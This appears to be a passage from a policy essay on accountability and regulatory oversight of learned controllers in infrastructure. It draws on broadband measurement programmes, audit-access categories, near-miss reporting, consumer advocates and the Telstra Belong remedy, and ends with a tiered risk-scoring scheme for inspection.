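In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm done through computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. To see how the barriers work, suppose a network company buys software that puts mobile cells to sleep, and for a year the software wakes the cells in one town too slowly.

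Nissenbaum calls one barrier to accountability "many hands". The supplier trained the model, perhaps using tools that another company published. The network company set the limit on connection quality, and a contractor installed the update. When the town council asks who slowed the phones, each can truthfully reply that somebody else made part of the decision. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, and they recommend auditing every stage of development as well as the finished system.

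Another barrier to accountability is that people treat bugs as nobody's fault because all software has errors. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since every statistical model is sometimes wrong. If the supplier promised forecasts that were right 94% of the time, it can say that the slow nights fall within the expected 6%. But people chose to accept that error rate, and an average of 94% across a network could include a town where the forecast fails every night.

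The network company may also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a bullet for a death it helped cause but did not intend. Cooper and colleagues dislike the phrase "accountable algorithms" for a similar reason, because it draws attention away from the people who own and run the algorithms.

The remaining barrier is that the supplier owns the model without being liable for it. The supplier cites trade secrecy to keep auditors out and disclaims responsibility in its contract. The regulator licenses the network company but not the supplier, so it questions a company that may be unable to answer.

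Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms that many people contribute to. Whoever is best placed to prevent the harm would pay for it, even without proof of fault. That would settle much of the argument between the supplier and the network company, but it would not help the town until someone discovered that its phones were slow.

### Duties to assign

| Arrangement | Who acts | Access needed | Main cost | How it fails |
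| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named owner | A senior manager at the operator | Everything about the controller, including the supplier's records | A small part of the manager's time | The manager takes the blame but has no power to change anything |
| Duty to measure effects | The operator, using a list of affected parties that the regulator has approved | Meters, volunteers and a comparison group | Staff, new data and some lost savings | The operator measures whatever is cheap or flattering |
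| Retained logs | The operator and the supplier | Readings, actions, versions and guardrail interventions | Storage and security | Someone deletes or alters the logs before an inspector asks |
| Scheduled and surprise inspections | The regulator or an auditor it chooses | Logs, staff, the site and a copy of the controller to test | Skilled inspectors, and the time of the operator's engineers | The operator prepares for the visit, or the inspector lacks the skill |
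| Near-miss reports | Engineers, who report to a neutral body | An account of each event | A small expert team to read the reports | Staff fear punishment and report nothing |
| Protected channel for staff | Anyone who works for the operator, supplier or contractor | A right to show the regulator confidential documents | Investigators and legal support | Employers retaliate, or staff do not know that a problem exists |
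| Public advocate | An independent office | Inspection results and a seat in the regulator's proceedings | Salaries and expert witnesses | It speaks for paying customers and forgets everyone else |

The named owner should be able to switch the controller off without asking permission, and should also answer for the supplier's part. This gives the operator a reason to demand access to the supplier's records before signing a contract. In the example above, the council would then have one person to question, and that person could not reply that only the supplier knows.

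The network company could meet the duty to measure by keeping every cell out of sleep mode on 16 randomly chosen nights a year and comparing speeds and failed calls in each town with those on ordinary nights. It would lose about 4% of a year's energy savings.

A full log of Luo and colleagues' cooling controller would take little storage. The controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings every five minutes, which comes to about 6.5 million numbers a year, or roughly 50 megabytes. Sage reads 69 inputs every 10 milliseconds, so a full log of one busy connection would take about 2.4 gigabytes a day. The operator of a fast controller could keep full logs for a random sample of connections and record every guardrail intervention on every connection.

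The operator could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file but does not reveal its contents. The regulator could then detect later tampering without storing the logs. It could not tell if the operator had left a reading out of the log in the first place.

### Measuring from volunteers' homes

Public broadband programmes show how outsiders can regularly measure a service's performance. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gives volunteers a device called a Whitebox, which connects to the home router and tests the line when it is lightly used. The FCC's *Thirteenth Measuring Broadband America Fixed Broadband Report* (2023), whose data anyone can download, covers 12 combinations of provider and technology. At busy hours, eight delivered at least the advertised download speed and four delivered 86–90% of it.

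The FCC's *Technical Appendix to the Thirteenth MBA Report* (2023) explains that the devices cost much more than a phone or browser test, but that weak wi-fi and old laptops do not distort their results. The programme had shipped over 28,000 devices since 2011. In autumn 2022, 4,818 were still reporting, and the report used data from 2,025. None of those were in Alaska, Hawaii, North Dakota or the District of Columbia, and 101 were in homes served by Charter, a large cable company. By the sample-size formula given earlier, if speeds vary by 20%, comparing two groups of 101 homes can reliably detect a change of about 8%, but not 2%.

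The programme also had to tell providers who the volunteers were so that the providers could confirm what speed each volunteer had bought. An earlier FCC study had found that 80% of broadband customers did not know their speed. The FCC did not tell providers which volunteer had which device, and the providers signed a code of conduct against gaming the tests. The FCC also argued that most providers had too many participants to favour them without improving service for everyone. That argument is less convincing for Mediacom, which had only 73 homes in the final sample.

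In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that providers had influenced the FCC's test results. According to Salon (2019), AT&T, Cox, Comcast and others pressed the FCC to remove unfavourable data, and the homes being tested received special treatment. TechNewsWorld adds that providers persuaded the FCC to drop some results by claiming that households had faulty equipment. AT&T denied manipulating its scores.

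Australia's results look better. Early reports from its measurement programme, which began in 2017, found that fixed lines on the national network delivered 80–85% of the plan's download speed at busy hours. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's *Households receive consistent broadband speeds on fixed line and wireless plans* (2026) gives a final figure of 99.4%. The share of underperforming lines, which almost never reach three-quarters of the plan's speed, fell from 13.9% in May 2018 to 5.6%. The programme probably helped by letting customers compare providers, but the network's owner also changed its wholesale charges over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the measurements.

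The Australian programme ended in June 2026, when its government funding ran out. PPC Land's *Australia's final NBN broadband report shows speeds near 100% of plan* (2026) reports 1,156 devices in the programme's last round. The ACCC will now rely on data it requires the companies to provide, which costs the public less but removes the independent check.

A panel for learned controllers could use the same kind of devices and also make its data public. The organiser could hide who is on the panel by asking a provider to confirm the plans of several thousand customers, only some of whom have a device. The organiser should also publish a reason for every result it drops. Some tests would have to run while the household is online, because a device that tests only when the line is quiet will not detect a download that ruins someone else's video call.

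### How much an inspector needs to see

Researchers usually classify audits by what the auditor can access. The table combines the categories from *Access Denied* (2025) and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) and applies them to controllers.

| Access | What the inspector gets | What it can show about a controller | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
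| Outside testing ("black-box") | The chance to use the system and record what it does | Harm to other people, as in the Prudentia tests | The cause, and anything inside a plant or data centre |
| Partial access ("grey-box") | Some inner workings, such as the controller's predictions | Whether it expected the result that followed | How the supplier trained it |
| Full access to the model ("white-box") | The model's weights and the ability to retrain it | Failures that outside tests miss, and proofs about single decisions | Usually the training data |
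| Records ("outside-the-box") | Code, data, methods, internal tests and details of use | Why people chose the objective, and what they knew | Whether the records match the controller now running |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. The same test still works after engineers redesign the model, which is useful for a cooling controller that retrains every day. For infrastructure, test results may not match how the system behaves in practice, although the paper says they are guaranteed to. An inspector cannot create a heatwave to test a live cooling plant, and a service may detect a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

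Casper and colleagues argue that auditors cannot adequately assess a model by testing it only from the outside. Auditors with access to its internals can mount stronger attacks on it and interpret it more thoroughly. Access to development records also lets them examine how the model was built and design tests for its likely weak points.

For most learned controllers, the records and a copy that the inspector can run are probably more useful to the inspector than the weights. REGUARD found serious faults without looking inside the controllers, while the objective, the trial results and the guardrail log exist only in the operator's files. The inspector needs the weights for a formal proof, or when searching for faults with the running copy gives unclear results. Outside testing is always necessary because the operator writes the records. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access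 they had, so that readers can tell a thorough inspection from a shallow one.

A scheduled inspection suits interviews and documents that take time to gather. On a surprise visit, the inspector can check that the running version of the optimizer matches the records, then ask the engineer on duty to switch to the fallback. The inspector should avoid visiting at hours when a failed switch would endanger anyone. If the inspector finds a fault, the operator should have a fixed time to repair it, as in the congestion safety audits described earlier.

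### Near misses and staff who speak up

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

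Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation have been able to report safety problems in confidence. NASA, rather than the regulator that can punish them, runs the system. Its staff remove names and send warnings to the people who can fix the problem. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

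The system has collected well over a million reports, but they do not show how often errors happen. A rise in reports may mean more errors or more willingness to report them. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but the effect of these reports is hard to separate from that of better aircraft and training.

For learned controllers, a near miss could be a guardrail that blocked a dangerous action, a fallback that failed its test, or a viewer study that got worse while the proxy improved. Reports of every routine guardrail action would overwhelm reviewers, so engineers might report only a sharp rise in their number. Pilots also have reasons to report near misses that software engineers usually lack, because pilots are on board the plane and have a licence to protect. A regulator could instead promise operators a smaller penalty for honest mistakes they report before an inspector finds them.

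When a company deliberately conceals a harm, insiders need a separate way to report it to investigators. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) proposes whistleblower protection as a way around trade secrecy, since people outside a company often cannot discover a harm. Katyal quotes a lawyer who had trouble finding plaintiffs for a case about hidden job advertisements: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

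American law protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to the government to report a suspected violation of law. But a cooling controller that takes more of its neighbours' water may not break any law. A licence or permit that limits the controller's effects would help, because staff could then report a breach of it.

### A body that speaks for people who cannot know

Most US states have a public consumer advocate, who represents households when a commission sets electricity prices. The work is technical and each household has little at stake, so few people would take part themselves. Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016) reports that in Ontario, which had no such advocate, large industrial and commercial users dominated consumer representation.

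*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) compared decisions on electricity companies from 1980 to 2007 in states with and without a consumer advocate. In states with one, commissions allowed shareholders a return 0.45 percentage points lower, which cut the average company's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. Households also paid less relative to other customers. The comparison adjusts for differences between states, but states did not get advocates at random. A lower return could also discourage useful investment. RMI, an American energy research organisation, cites a 2013 study that put the saving at $42 a year for the average household in selected states.

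Those advocates had a published price to argue about. An advocate for people affected by learned controllers would first have to find the harm, so the advocate's office would need inspection results and the right to request new measurements. Its mandate should name neighbours, couriers and other people who pay no bill. Otherwise, the office would probably concentrate on customers, because they fund it.

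Katz and Schneider (2023) report that utility advocates now have to cover working groups, task forces, legislative hearings and public meetings as well as formal price cases. A levy of 10 cents a month on each of two million customers would raise $2.4 million a year. That would perhaps pay for a dozen specialists, who could follow only the most important controllers.

Political support may be the harder part. In *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, Holburn and Vanden Bergh found that Democratic state governments were more likely to create advocates when they were unsure of re-election, especially advocates who represented only households. They explain this as a way to protect poorly organised supporters. People who do not know that a controller affects them are even less organised, and no politician can count on their votes.

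### A slower service and a small loss

An Australian case shows how a regulator can obtain a remedy when each person has lost very little. NBN Co owns the national broadband network and sells access to retailers such as Telstra. In May 2020 it introduced a service with the same download speed as an existing one but half the upload speed, for A$7 a month less. In October and November 2020, Telstra moved 8,897 customers of its cheaper brand, Belong, to the slower service without telling them. The regulator, the ACCC, alleged in court that Telstra did not lower their bills, as it announced in *Telstra in court for alleged misleading representations about Belong broadband speed*.

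People made this decision, but a learned controller set to minimise wholesale cost, with download speed as its only measure of quality, would have made the same choice.

Telstra's wholesale saving was about A$62,000 a month. By that measure, each customer lost A$84 a year, far less than a lawyer would charge. A customer whose video calls froze could easily have blamed the wi-fi. A measurement panel might also have missed the slowdown, because the FCC's method removes a volunteer's data when the line appears to have moved to a slower plan, even if the provider caused the change.

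Telstra reported itself in April 2021, but its report covered only 2,553 customers, who had joined while Telstra was promising 40 megabits per second in its published material. It later found another 232. The ACCC also sued on behalf of 6,112 people to whom Telstra had described the plan only as "premium" or something similar. In February 2025 the Federal Court found that Telstra had misled both groups. The self-report mattered, but alone it would have left out more than two-thirds of the customers.

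The ACCC's *Telstra fined $18 million for misleading Belong customers over broadband speed claims* and the ACCC's *Undertaking to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2025) set out the remedy:

1. Telstra pays a penalty of A$18 million.
2. Each customer receives A$15 for every month on the slower service, about twice the wholesale saving. The total exceeds A$2.3 million, or roughly A$260 each.
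3. In the larger group, current customers get a credit without having to claim it. Former customers get up to three emails, and a text message if an email bounces.
4. Telstra hands that group's unclaimed money to a public registrar, so it cannot keep it.
5. By June 2027 Telstra must tell the ACCC how much it paid and how much went unclaimed.

The payments imply about 153,000 customer-months on the slower service, which saved Telstra about A$1.07 million. The penalty and repayments total about 19 times that amount. Leaving aside legal costs and reputation, a company that expected less than a 1 in 19 chance of being caught would still have profited on average, so large penalties deter hidden harm only if somebody is looking for it.

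The remedy would be harder to calculate with a learned controller. Telstra had a list of the accounts it had moved, but a controller might slow different customers on different evenings, so the operator would need logs to work out who lost what. More than four years passed between Telstra's change and the court's finding, so logs kept for one year would have been gone. If the logs show only which area was affected, the regulator could order a flat credit for everyone there. If each person's loss is a few cents, or the people affected have no account, the money could go to a local fund, such as one that repairs the water supply.

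The operator should pay first and then recover the supplier's share under their contract, so that affected people do not have to wait for the two to settle the blame. NBN Co had only offered a cheaper service, so it had no case to answer for sharing the cost. There would be a case for a supplier to share the cost if it had hidden a fault in its controller.

Regulators should also look closely at non-cash remedies. StreamTV Insider's *Charter slapped with $174M consumer fraud settlement in New York* describes a similar dispute over broadband speeds. More than 700,000 subscribers shared $62.5 million in refunds, while 2.2 million received free access to streaming services and premium channels, valued at about $100 each. Free streaming is of little use to subscribers whose connections are too slow for video.

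### Objections to more oversight

Operators already suffer the losses from many failures. If a cooling controller overheats Google's servers, Google loses equipment and customers, so its engineers have good reason to prevent it. Inspectors therefore have a strong reason not to spend time on losses that fall on the operator. But that incentive does not protect neighbours, or customers who cannot detect a worse service. Telstra saved money from the change that harmed its customers.

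The savings also reach many people, since using less electricity for cooling lowers emissions and better matching leaves fewer riders without a car. Requiring an inspector to approve every controller before it starts would lose some of these benefits, and sometimes the delay would do more harm than the controller. If an operator can quickly reverse a controller, the regulator can let it start and measure its effects as it runs. This does not fully answer the objection, because even measurement takes engineers away from improvements.

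Information about a controller can help attackers. To limit this risk, inspectors can read sensitive files on the operator's premises and leave thresholds and locations out of their published findings. Some risk remains, because each person given access is another person an attacker can deceive or bribe.

The cost of inspection is a serious problem for small systems, so no single level of inspection suits both small and large ones. Suppose a building spends $50,000 a year on energy for cooling, and a learned controller saves 9% of it, or $4,500. A five-day inspection at $1,000 a day would cost $5,000, more than the controller saves in a year. The same inspection would cost less than 0.02% of the $30 million a year that Lyft estimated its matching system earned.

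### How much oversight a controller warrants

A regulator could score each controller from 0 to 2 on three questions:

- **Reach:** how many people outside the operator does it affect? Fewer than 10,000 scores 0, up to a million scores 1, and more scores 2.
- **Reversibility:** what remains after someone switches it off? Nothing lasting scores 0, a loss that money can repair scores 1, and death, lasting injury or permanent damage scores 2.
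- **Detection:** can affected people discover the harm? If they can notice it and trace it, the score is 0. If they can notice but not trace it, the score is 1, and if they cannot notice it, the score is 2.

A controller with a total score of 0–2 would need only a named owner, logs, an inventory entry and the protected staff channel. At 3–4, the operator would also measure effects on each listed party, report near misses and have a scheduled inspection every two years. At 5–6, the regulator would add yearly inspections, surprise visits and outside measurement, and the public advocate would see the results. Any controller that scores 2 for reversibility would be placed in the highest level, so that a low score for reach cannot offset a risk to life.

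| Controller | Reach | Reversibility | Detection | Oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling in one office building, with a tested fallback | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lowest |
| Google's job-scheduling rule, if it affects only Google's own teams | 0 | 0 | 2 | Lowest |
| YouTube's video compression | 2 | 0 | 2 | Middle |
| Lyft's matching of drivers and riders | 2 | 1 | 1 | Middle |
| Cell switching across a large city with overlapping coverage | 2 | 0 | 1 | Middle |
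| Cell switching in a valley with one mast | 0 | 2 | 1 | Highest |
| Data-centre cooling that draws on a shrinking aquifer | 1 | 2 | 2 | Highest |

The boundaries are a matter of judgement, and a regulator should adjust them after a few years of inspections. Each score applies to a controller in a particular place, so the same cell-switching software appears at two levels. But a supplier that sells one cooling controller to 5,000 buildings should count the people in all of them when it scores its own reach. Otherwise a fault in a widely sold product would look like thousands of small, unrelated risks.

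Operators will be tempted to score themselves low. An unknown should therefore count as 2 until the operator provides evidence, and a fallback should lower the reversibility score only if an inspector has seen it work. The regulator could also spot-check a random tenth of the lowest group each year.

Suppose a regulator oversees 200 controllers, with 120 at the lowest level, 60 in the middle and 20 at the highest. If a middle-level inspection takes five days, a highest-level controller takes 15 days a year and a spot check takes one day, the total is 462 inspector-days a year. Two or three inspectors could do that work, compared with 15 if every controller received the highest level of oversight.
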